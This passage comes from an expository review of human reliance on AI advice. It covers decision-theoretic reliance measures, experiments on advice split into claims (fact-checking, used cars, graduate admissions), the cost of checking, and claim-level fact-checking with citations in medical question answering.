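All these measures grade people by how the case turned out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, likewise defines overreliance and underreliance by whether the advice was correct. This can penalise good decisions. The physician who correctly put the probability of disease at 67% withheld treatment because the threshold for treating was 75%. Two in three such patients have the disease, and a study that counts "treat" as correct whenever the patient is ill will record a detrimental overriding for each of them, even though the physician made the best decision available.

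Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the rule "follow when right, reject when wrong" because nobody knows at the time whether the AI is right. A person can only judge whether the AI's answer or their own is more likely to be correct. They build on a distinction that Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld drew in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the advice proved correct, and strategy-graded reliance is judged by the expected performance of the person and the AI.

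The outcome-based rule can also produce contradictory diagnoses. With interface B, 16 of the 24 errors come from following wrong advice, which suggests that people rely on the AI too much. Yet they would make only 20 errors if they always followed it, which suggests that they rely on it too little.

Guo and colleagues' alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It needs three reference scores:

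- The **rational baseline** is the score from always following whichever of the two, person or AI, is better on average.
- The **rational benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks the answer with the better prospects each time.
- The **mis-reliant benchmark** is the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach if they had to side with the AI in as many disagreements as the real person did.

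The distance from the baseline to the benchmark is the most that combining the two answers can add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

Suppose the 30 disagreements between the person and the AI concern X-rays, 20 sharp and 10 blurred. The AI is right about 18 of the sharp ones and 2 of the blurred ones, and the person is right about the rest. Always following the AI gives the baseline of 60 + 18 + 2 = 80, where 60 is the number of cases both get right. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp images and the person on blurred ones, which gives 60 + 18 + 8 = 86.

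One person follows the AI in all 30 disagreements and scores 80. That is the best possible score at that rate of agreement, so the reliance loss is 1 and the discrimination loss is 0. Another person follows the AI in 20 disagreements, the ideal number, but on 15 sharp images and 5 blurred ones. This person scores 79 on average, with a reliance loss of 0 and a discrimination loss of 7/6, which is above 1 because the score is below the baseline. The two scores are nearly equal, but the first person needs to rely on the AI less often, while the second needs to consider blurring when deciding whether to follow it. Even the ideal decision-maker gets four of the disagreements wrong and has a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.8, so a value below 1 on either measure does not prove that someone used the advice badly.

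Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments:

- In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers, so the study was a poor test of complementarity. Stating the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review, with a similar reliance loss.
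- In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs beat both the person alone and the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Participants did follow the AI too often, as the original paper had suspected, but this cost them little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.
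- In a 2021 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw both together, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The Bansal result matters most for the design of advice, because telling people to trust the AI less would have recovered very little of what they lost. But the sizes of these losses depend on how Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark. When every case is a different text, the data can't show, for any given text, how often the AI is right on cases just like it. Their main figures therefore use an upper bound that assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known each case's recorded outcome, which brings back some of the hindsight they object to. They report that their conclusions also hold with a more cautious estimate that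 groups similar cases.

The framework also needs a change before researchers can use it to compare verdicts with lists of claims. Guo and colleagues assume that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who already has the case and the AI's answer. This assumption is reasonable when the explanation highlights words in a review that the person can read. It fails for the physician, who has never seen the AI's records and learns something new from the claim about them. A list of claims can therefore raise the benchmark. Researchers would have to calculate a separate benchmark for each format, or they could mistake the benefit of extra information for better discrimination.

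### Measuring acceptance claim by claim

If people can accept part of the advice, a study can also record what they did with each part. Three measures would carry the distinction between agreement and discrimination down to single claims:

- **True-claim acceptance** is the number of true claims a person accepts, divided by the number of true claims shown.
- **False-claim rejection** is the number of false claims a person rejects, divided by the number of false claims shown.
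- **Consistency** is whether the final decision follows from the claims the person kept, together with any private evidence.

The share of claims a person judges correctly has the same problem as team accuracy. If nine claims in ten are true, a person who accepts everything scores 90% without reading any of them. That person accepts 100% of the true claims and rejects 0% of the false ones, so researchers need to report both rates. They also need to tell people what accepting a claim means. The physician might believe the AI's description of its records but reject the claim because the records come from a different kind of patient. Scoring that as a failure to accept a true claim would penalise good use of private evidence. The hindsight objection also applies, since it may be reasonable to accept a false claim that one has no way to check.

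Consistency requires a calculation of where the accepted claims lead. With the same strengths of evidence as before, and with the bedside observation always counted, the physician should finish at these probabilities:

| Claims the physician accepts | Probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Lab result and record pattern | 67% |
| Lab result only | 40% |
| Record pattern only | 33% |
| Neither | 14% |

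A physician who rejects the record pattern but still answers 67% has not applied that rejection to the decision, perhaps because the AI's verdict was also on the screen. This physician needs help combining evidence. A physician who answers 67% after accepting a false record pattern has reasoned consistently from a false claim, and needs help checking evidence instead.

To use this test, researchers must either tell people how strong each claim is or ask them how strong they think it is. They should record a probability as well as a decision. Fogliato and colleagues found that the probabilities people stated did not correspond uniformly to their yes-or-no predictions, so researchers can't safely infer one from the other.

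Existing studies record some of this information. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate AI assessments of a used car's photographs and specifications, but recorded only their final judgment of whether the price was reasonable or overpriced. The data therefore don't show which assessment a participant doubted when overruling the AI. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) comes closer to the first two measures because participants rated the accuracy of individual claims, some correct and some incorrect, but the ratings don't show whether a claim affected a later decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares how often people followed correct and incorrect AI predictions about claims, but judging the claim was the whole decision, so the figures measure reliance on a complete verdict. The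 consistency test and the combined use of all three measures are an extension proposed here, not an established method.

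## Do people decide better when advice comes in parts?

Few experiments have varied whether people receive an AI's advice whole or in parts. In the two closest to a direct test, one on factual claims and one on used-car prices, seeing the parts did not make people better at telling right advice from wrong. A study of university admissions had a more encouraging result, but its AI was right only about half the time. Participants in that study judged each part themselves and could argue with the AI about it.

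### Checking a claim step by step

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), He, Hemmer and colleagues asked 233 people to judge whether ten factual claims were true or false. Each claim combined three sub-facts. One stated that a trade agreement is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it. An AI split each claim into its sub-facts, retrieved three Wikipedia excerpts for each, judged each sub-fact and combined the answers into a verdict. The researchers chose the claims so that the verdict was right on seven and wrong on three. Whenever the verdict was wrong, the AI had also misjudged at least one sub-fact, so anyone who checked the parts had a chance to find the mistake.

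All participants gave a first answer from the documents, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. They worked in one of four groups:

- **Verdict only:** participants read all the documents on one page and then saw the AI's verdict.
- **Steps shown:** participants did the same, but the verdict came with the three sub-facts and the AI's answer to each.
- **Steps checked:** participants judged each sub-fact from its own documents first, then saw the verdict and the AI's answers next to their own.
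- **Steps checked and documents rated:** participants also rated how useful each document was.

The first two columns below average the results for individual claims, and d′ follows from those averages.

| Group | Followed right advice | Overruled wrong advice | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 86% | 34% | 71% | 0.69 |
| Steps shown | 86% | 24% | 67% | 0.37 |
| Steps checked | 80% | 34% | 66% | 0.43 |
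| Steps checked and documents rated | 74% | 32% | 62% | 0.19 |

People who saw only the AI's verdict were significantly more accurate than the other three groups, and roughly matched the AI's 70% accuracy. People who saw the AI's steps followed correct advice no more often than the verdict-only group and caught fewer errors, even though the AI's wrong answer to at least one sub-fact was on the screen.

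RAIR and RSR, the two ratios for initial disagreements with the AI, support the same conclusion. Their sum would be about 1 if people switched at random. It was 1.33 for people who saw only the verdict, 1.01 for those who saw the steps, 1.13 for those who checked the steps, and 0.98 for those who also rated documents. These figures are rough because each participant saw only three wrong verdicts.

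He and colleagues conclude that checking the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. On the three misleading claims, people who checked the steps did better than people who saw the steps without having to check them, but no better than people who saw only the verdict. Checking may therefore undo some of the harm of showing the steps.

The results for individual claims suggest that checking the steps also made people more likely to call a claim false. On the five true claims, the group that checked the steps was right 63% of the time, compared with 75% for the group that saw only the verdict. On the five false claims, the group that checked the steps did slightly better, at 69% compared with 66%. This tendency helped when the AI wrongly accepted a claim. For example, when the AI accepted a false description of a moth, 26% of the people who checked the steps rejected it, compared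 with 9% of the verdict-only group. But when the AI wrongly rejected a true claim about a luxury train company, about 15% of the people who checked the steps overruled it, compared with 33% of the verdict-only group.

Part of this may be because a composite claim is true only if every part is true, so wrongly doubting one part is enough to reject a true claim. Participants who checked the steps judged about 73% of the sub-facts correctly. If their mistakes were independent and equally common on true and false sub-facts, they would accept all three parts of a true claim only 39% of the time (0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73), but would reject a claim with one false part 86% of the time. Seeing the AI's answers afterwards could correct some of these mistakes.

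The largest loss in accuracy was on a true claim about a Wampanoag chief's service in the Second World War. Accuracy was 80% in the group that saw only the verdict and 50% in the group that checked the steps. The documents did not contain enough to verify one of the claim's three sub-facts. A premise that a user can't confirm may still be true, but a list of items to check makes it easy to count "not confirmed" as "false". The risk is smaller when premises support a conclusion independently, but in this experiment every part had to be true for the claim to be true.

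He and colleagues also split the people who checked the steps in half by how accurately they had judged the sub-facts. The more accurate half made 70% of their final decisions correctly, and the other half 58%. This is weak evidence that decomposition helps people who work through the parts properly, because people who judge sub-facts well are probably better at fact-checking in general, and the final answer depends on the sub-facts anyway. Even the more accurate half only matched the average of the whole verdict-only group.

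### Agreement between the parts

Mishra and colleagues ran an experiment with used-car listings to test whether people can use the parts without having to judge each one first. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then recruited 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price. The AI model GPT-5.1 had assessed each price in three separate calls, using the photographs in one, the specifications in another and both in the third. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and the other half also saw the two component assessments. Some participants in each half also received written explanations. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, and the combined verdict was right for 75% of the listings.

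People who saw the components followed right advice more often (74.7% of the time, against 69.8%) and overruled wrong advice less often (35.8%, against 41.9%). Their accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher, which could be due to chance (p = 0.074). The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 3.7 points or more, so a small gain may be real. But people were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong with the components (d′ = 0.30) and without them (d′ = 0.31), which suggests that any gain came from agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. At these rates, showing the components would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 55% of the time.

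The change occurred almost entirely on listings where the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed:

| | Components hidden | Components shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agree: overruled wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagree: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagree: overruled wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

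Showing people the separate components persuaded them when the components agreed, but had almost no effect when they disagreed. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that the components would help most when they disagreed, because a combined verdict hides the conflict.

The researchers deliberately selected listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the components agreed. Outside the laboratory, agreement can be strong evidence that a verdict is right. Suppose two yes-or-no assessments are each right 75% of the time and make their errors independently. They will both be right in about 56% of cases and both wrong in about 6%, so when they agree they are right 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the figure stays at 75%. Two assessments from the same model probably fall somewhere in between. Participants received no feedback on their answers,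 so they couldn't have learned that agreement was uninformative in this experiment, and it is a little unfair to call their response to it a mistake.

Participants took agreement between the components as reassurance, but they didn't take disagreement as a warning. Their response to disagreement is harder to defend, because if a verdict is more likely than average to be right when the components agree, it must be less likely than average to be right when they disagree. Mishra and colleagues suggest some possible reasons. The interface didn't explain what a disagreement meant. The photo-based assessment also tended to favour the asking price, so a conflict with the specifications may not have seemed informative. Participants also may not have looked at the components on every trial; nobody recorded whether they did.

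The written explanations raised overall accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. People who saw them followed correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%, which was nearly as large an increase as the components produced. The fall in how often people overruled wrong advice was smaller, from 40.0% to 37.7%, and could be chance. But there was no clear sign that explanations increased agreement more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. People who received both components and explanations did best, with 66.9% correct, but would have scored 75% by copying the AI.

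The parts in this experiment were judgments about types of input. A buyer who doubts the assessment "Reasonable, going by the photographs" doesn't know which feature of the photographs to look at again, whereas a claim such as "the rear door has been resprayed" would give the buyer something to check. The explanations contained some detail of this kind. The components improved accuracy slightly more when explanations accompanied them (3.0 points, against 1.4 without), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The result is therefore stronger evidence about component assessments than about lists of factual claims.

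Mishra and colleagues propose showing the components only when they disagree, which would remove the persuasive effect of agreement. They also propose explaining the conflict and telling users how much it lowers the advice's reliability. Before telling users about reliability, developers would need to establish that disagreement predicts errors in their system.

### Arguing about each part

In both experiments, the AI's advice stayed the same when a user rejected part of it. The system in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) lets users change the AI's assessment of a part by arguing about it. The researchers tested it with 153 people who had been admitted to graduate programmes in the United States. Each person made admission decisions about four applicants, based on synthetic profiles with attributes such as grades, test scores and the strength of recommendation letters.

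One group worked alone. Another made a prediction, then saw the AI's prediction and how much each attribute had raised or lowered the applicant's estimated chances. The deliberation group first entered their own figure for each attribute, then saw the AI's figures next to theirs and could discuss any of them with the AI in a chat. Both groups with AI help received advice in parts, so the experiment compares reading the parts with working through them.

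After a discussion, the system updated the AI's figure for the attribute:

new AI figure = [(1 − U) × AI's figure + S × user's figure] / (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the user's argument, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model rated the argument on criteria such as clarity, evidence and logic. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 percentage points to the chance of admission, and the user thinks they subtract 5. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the two figures have equal weight, and the AI's estimate moves to +4. It moves further when the argument is rated stronger or the AI is less certain. But it never moves away from the user's, and a bad argument that is well presented moves it as far as a sound one with the same rating. Some participants thought the AI changed its figures too much, and 13 of the 48 people in the deliberation group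 were unsure why or how it had changed them.

The deliberation group was right 59.8% of the time, and the group that read the parts was right 52.4% of the time. When the advice was wrong, deliberators followed it 47% of the time, compared with 65% in the other group. They rejected right advice slightly more often (32%, compared with 29%), but that difference could be chance. Calculated from these averages, d′ was 0.54 with deliberation and 0.17 without, so deliberation appears to have helped people tell right advice from wrong in this study.

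The researchers say that this result may not hold when the AI is accurate. They deliberately chose hard cases, on which the AI was right only about half the time, so people lost little by ignoring it. The deliberators mostly ignored it. Their median weight of advice was 0.085, compared with 0.538 in the other group, and at least a quarter of them didn't move toward its advice at all. They also weren't significantly more accurate than the people who worked alone, so deliberation may have helped mainly by protecting people's own judgment from a poor adviser. On ordinary cases, the AI was right 80% of the time. If participants treated the advice of an AI that accurate in the same way, deliberators would be right about 65% of the time and the other group about 64%, both far below the AI alone.

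The format also changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. Deliberators committed to a figure for every attribute, had a conversation, saw the AI make concessions and spent about seven times as long on each decision.

The experiment includes a clear example of partial acceptance. The AI added 11 points to an applicant's chances for coming from the United States and subtracted 4 for coming from Asia. Fifteen of the 48 deliberators noticed the bias, and some asked the AI why an applicant's country should matter. They could reject that item and keep what the AI said about grades and test scores. A bare verdict would not have let them do this, and might not have revealed the bias. The paper doesn't report whether the people who noticed the bias made better decisions.

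Some other evidence suggests that being able to act on part of the advice matters. According to Mishra and colleagues, a 2025 study by Jack Furby and colleagues showed people the intermediate concepts that an image classifier had used. This brought people's answers closer to the model's but did not make them more accurate. People's agreement with the model reflected how well it was performing only when they could correct the concepts.

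These experiments barely test the strongest theoretical reason for decomposed advice, which is that it helps people combine the AI's evidence with evidence that only they have. None of them set out to give participants private evidence. In the fact-checking and used-car studies, people saw the same documents, or the same photographs and specifications, as the AI. Participants in the admissions study came closest to having it, because they knew things about universities that the model didn't use. One argued that middle-ranking institutions may give higher grades, so a good average there should count for less. The experiments mostly show whether people can use the parts to detect an AI's errors, which is harder when they have no evidence beyond the AI's.

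### The effort of checking

A list of claims gives the user more work. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people weigh this work against its likely benefit, and that overreliance partly results from that choice. Its five studies, with 731 participants in total, found that the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people followed wrong advice. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. Splitting a verdict into ten claims that are each as hard to check as the verdict would make it harder to verify.

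People can have little reason to check AI advice, as the payments in the fact-checking experiment show. He and colleagues paid each participant £4 plus 5 pence for every correct answer. Someone who always copied the AI would get seven answers right. Perfect checking would add three more, worth 15 pence, for what the researchers expected to be 20 to 30 minutes of work. A physician has much better reasons to check, but must also leave time for other patients.

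Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call having a high need for cognition, also benefited more.

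Rating the documents in the fact-checking experiment was meant to work this way, but it backfired. Participants rated three documents for each of three sub-facts, which added nine judgments per claim, or 90 over the session. They reported a significantly higher mental load than any other group and more frustration than the verdict-only group. They also judged the sub-facts less accurately than people who didn't have to rate documents. He and colleagues think the extra load outweighed any benefit from closer reading. Forcing people to attend to a part is probably worthwhile only if the judgment they have to make bears directly on the decision, and whether a document offers "partial" or "full" support bears only indirectly on whether a claim is true.

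Deliberators in the admissions study took a median of 236 seconds per decision, compared with 33 for people who read the AI's parts and 23 for people who worked alone. Even so, they did not report significantly more mental demand or effort than the other groups. At 40 such decisions a day, deliberating would take about two and a quarter hours longer than reading the parts. Deliberators also trusted the AI less and were less satisfied than people working alone. Lower trust was reasonable because the AI was wrong half the time, but it could still lead an employer or a customer to choose a different product.

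In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, De Jong (2026) expects such designs to struggle in workplaces that reward speed, especially if a competing tool gives the same advice without the delay. Users may also get used to the prompts and click through them, as they do with repeated security warnings. Most studies in this field last a single session, so they can't show whether people who check every part in their first week still do so after six months.

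Effort also depends on whether people think they can check the advice. In 2025 de Jong, Ville Paananen and colleagues tested partial explanations, which give only some of the AI's reasoning, as a form of cognitive forcing. According to de Jong's summary, participants engaged with the task when they felt able to reason independently and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. People with a high need for cognition again responded differently from others.

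Expertise in the subject seems to help more than familiarity with AI. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to overrule wrong advice. In the fact-checking experiment, people who said they knew more about language models trusted the AI more and were slightly less accurate. But Mishra and colleagues cite a clinical imaging study in which more detailed AI output helped the less experienced users most, perhaps because experts could already see what the detail showed.

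The physician can easily check the lab result but already knows it, and has no access to the records behind the only new claim. If physicians engage only with the claims they feel able to judge, as de Jong's participants did with their tasks, they will examine the lab result and accept the new claim without checking it.

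## Do sources attached to claims help users catch errors?

If the AI's claim about past patients came with a link to a study or a clinical guideline, the physician could check the claim against it. Developers have built systems that attach a source to every claim in an answer, and clinicians say they trust these answers more. There is much less evidence that the sources help them catch more errors. In the most detailed study so far, physicians were more likely to replace a correct answer with the AI's wrong one when they thought a citation supported the AI's answer.

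### How a system checks an answer claim by claim

Splitting answers into single claims began as a way to grade language models. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) traces the method to FActScore, which measures what share of the claims in a long text are correct. These claims are called atomic facts, the smallest statements that someone can check separately, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer".

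Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a system of this kind for medical questions, which they first presented in 2025. They cut guidelines on prostate and breast cancer into overlapping passages of a few hundred words each. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, then works through five steps:

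1. It receives the seven passages closest to the user's question and writes an answer from them.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. For each fact, it receives the seven passages closest to that fact and labels the fact true or false.
4. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer using the corrected facts.

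Searching again for each fact worked better than reusing the passages behind the original answer. The model can also pick out the passage that best matches each fact for the user to read. Its first choice was right 75% of the time, and its top three included the right passage 92% of the time. An interface that showed only one passage per fact would therefore show the wrong one about a quarter of the time.

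Medically trained raters checked the results. On the 50 questions the researchers used to tune the system, it flagged 78% of the wrong facts. On three other sets of questions it flagged only about half (46% to 52%), though it almost never flagged a correct fact. It caught 50%, 38% and 25% of outright fabrications on the three sets the researchers built themselves, but each figure comes from only a handful of cases. The answers improved most on 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Half of those answers got better and 7.5% got worse.

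A passed check is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 6% of the claims in a draft are wrong, and the checker flags 46% of the wrong claims and 1% of the right ones, as it did on the tumour board cases. About 3.4% of the claims it passes are still wrong. If errors are independent, an answer with seven passed claims has a 21% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 35% for seven unchecked claims. That is an improvement, but a physician who sees seven ticks may not expect about one such answer in five to contain an error.

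Splitting the answer into separate facts may not be the best way to correct it. Vladika and colleagues also had models criticise and revise their whole answers without splitting them. On a benchmark of guideline questions, GPT-4o gained 2.9 points from this simpler method and 1.1 from the fact-by-fact check, while newer Gemini models gained about the same from both. Some smaller models did better with the fact-by-fact check. The simpler method can't show the user which passage supports which claim.

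### What a check of single claims can miss

An answer can mislead even when every claim in it passes a check, because splitting the answer into claims can remove a condition that a claim depends on. "In patients with healthy kidneys, give the full dose" may become "give the full dose", which a guideline passage about healthy patients will appear to support. Splitting can also remove the connection between claims. If a system splits "Halve the dose because the patient has kidney disease" and checks only "the patient has kidney disease" and "halve the dose", it doesn't check whether kidney disease is a reason to halve the dose. If the split is too coarse, one label has to cover both a true statement and a false one.

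Claims that are each true can also be misleading when combined. "The patient started the antibiotic on Monday" and "the rash appeared on Wednesday" may both be correct, but together they suggest that the antibiotic caused the rash, which is not part of either claim. An answer may also cite two guidelines that recommend a treatment, with an accurate link to each, when both guidelines rely on the same trial. Counting them as two independent reasons is a mistake called correlation neglect, and the links make it more tempting because they lead to two separate documents.

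Some ticks mark claims that were checked only against the user's own question. The guidelines don't contain details about individual patients, so Vladika and colleagues let the system treat the question as a source too. Otherwise it would label patient details false because no guideline mentions them. This is a sensible fix, but if a physician types that the lab result is abnormal, the tick next to "the lab result is abnormal" confirms only that the AI copied the statement correctly.

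Claims also need more labels than true and false. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset for checking medical claims, uses five, including one for partial support. People scored 96 out of 100 at recognising full support but only 79 at recognising partial support, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. GPT-4o scored 83 and 45. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4o, but partly supported claims seem to be hard for readers too.

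Omissions are the hardest failure to see, because there is no claim to label. If an answer is scored by the share of its claims that are correct, a single true sentence gets a perfect score even if it leaves out the allergy that rules out the treatment. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags content missing from AI summaries of medical documents. In a preliminary study with three clinicians, the clinicians' own detection of omissions rose by about 10 percentage points with the tool, which could be chance, and they marked only about half of the tool's flags. Coverage rose from 50% to 79% when every omission the tool flagged was counted, whether or not the clinician marked it. The tool can compare a summary with its original, but a checker of advice has no document that lists everything a recommendation for one patient should have mentioned.

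### Trust rises when sources appear

*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) reports a randomised study of UroBot, a urology chatbot that includes references in its answers and shows previews of the cited text. Thirty urologists compared it with ChatGPT over ten rounds of cases. They rated UroBot higher for correct recommendations (73%, against 50%) and for sources they could verify (84%, against 35%), and they preferred it for trust. More than a quarter of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or didn't exist. Because the study compared two separate systems, the urologists may have preferred UroBot for its better answers, its better sources or both.

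A larger trial tested claim-by-claim checking of AI recommendations for cancer care. In *Atomic fact-checking increases clinician trust* (May 2026), Lisa Adams, who also worked on the system for cancer questions, and her colleagues reported 7,476 ratings from 356 clinicians. Splitting recommendations into claims linked to guidelines raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%, a large effect (d = 0.94, or nearly one standard deviation). Vladika and colleagues add that the format earned much more trust than traditional ways of explaining AI output.

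The outcome measured here is trust, and more trust is good only when the recommendation is sound. To show that clinicians judged the advice better, a trial would have to include wrong recommendations and find that trust in them fell, or rose less than trust in right ones. The headline figures give one rate of trust per format and don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so they could equally reflect better judgment or clinicians trusting everything more.

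*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations. This happened even when the citations were chosen at random, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

### When checking is worth the effort

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people decide only if it helps them verify the AI's answer. Describing how the AI reached its answer isn't enough on its own. Mazes are an ideal case because anyone can follow the AI's route to the exit and see whether it crosses a wall. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, which treats overreliance as partly a choice about effort. Fok and Weld warn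 that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. A physician can't confirm a diagnosis by reading a guideline passage the way someone can confirm a route by following a line.

In a simple version of the cost-benefit account, a check is worthwhile when

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Attaching sources to claims can make checking worthwhile by making it faster. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a check reveals half of its errors, and an undetected error causes an hour of extra work. Checking then saves an average of three minutes of work per case. A physician who needs ten minutes to find the right guideline would lose time by checking, but one who can read a highlighted passage in a minute would save time.

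The same sources can also make checking seem less necessary. If a citation makes the physician think that the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, checking seems worth about 36 seconds, so the physician doesn't read even the one-minute passage. A source can therefore make checking quicker but also less frequent. Whether users catch more errors depends on which effect is larger and on whether the passage would have exposed the error.

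In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources, although they opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Kim's team had chosen sources with correct, high-quality information. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, who describe the experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), suspect that the sources' credibility mattered more than their contents.

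Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which were wrong. They made the evidence much easier to reach by putting two documents behind a click in the same window as each verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty figure. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

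Almost everyone looked at the evidence. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the two apart fairly well:

| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% | 0.98 |
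| Uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% | 1.03 |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 0.98 |

Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, but people who had them opened less of the evidence. On the measure Warren and colleagues report, participants without an explanation opened 83% of the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. Some people evidently used the explanation as a substitute for the documents. This did no visible harm here, where the explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, but it could if an explanation left out an important passage. People who trusted the AI more also used the evidence less, as the cost-benefit account would predict, although the correlation was small.

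The experiment can't show that access to evidence enabled people to spot the AI's errors, because every group had access to the documents. Warren and colleagues nevertheless come close to concluding this. The participants' choice also differs from a real decision, since someone who picks "do more research" hasn't yet committed to an answer. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so it isn't a separate piece of evidence.

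When the researchers asked pilot participants whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to it. With short documents and enough time, a reader may not need the AI's verdict. Participants also wanted to know who had written the documents. Because the researchers had hidden the names, some judged credibility by other signs, such as whether a document contained statistics.

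### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues studied what physicians do after reading the sources. They built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and answers with citations. 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and then kept or changed their original answer.

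Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They were also somewhat selective about when to follow CORA. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time (RAIR). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time (RSR). These rates add up to about 129%, compared with the 100% expected if physicians had switched at random.

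The results look different once they are divided by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

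Physicians who saw a citation that seemed to support CORA's advice were more likely to accept the advice when it was right, but much less likely to resist it when it was wrong. They gave up their own answer about 77% of the time when CORA was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. Once they found support, they did little more to tell right advice from wrong.

In the first row, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements, so the 15 physicians who lost a correct answer by switching had made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. In the second row, where no citation seemed supportive, CORA was still right in 50 disagreements and the physician in 25. The physicians ended up right in only 40 of these 75 cases, when always switching would have given them 50. By the same counts, copying CORA throughout would have scored 87.5%. Advising physicians to distrust citations would probably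 have lowered their accuracy, although Chanda and colleagues are right that misplaced deference is a safety risk.

The citations did help indicate which answers were right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them thought the citations supported its answer and 66% of the time when they didn't. Those percentages imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers seemed to have support. A passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question. Since CORA was right on 87.5% of these questions overall, finding a supportive passage should make a reader only slightly more confident in an answer, while failing to find one should make the reader much less confident.

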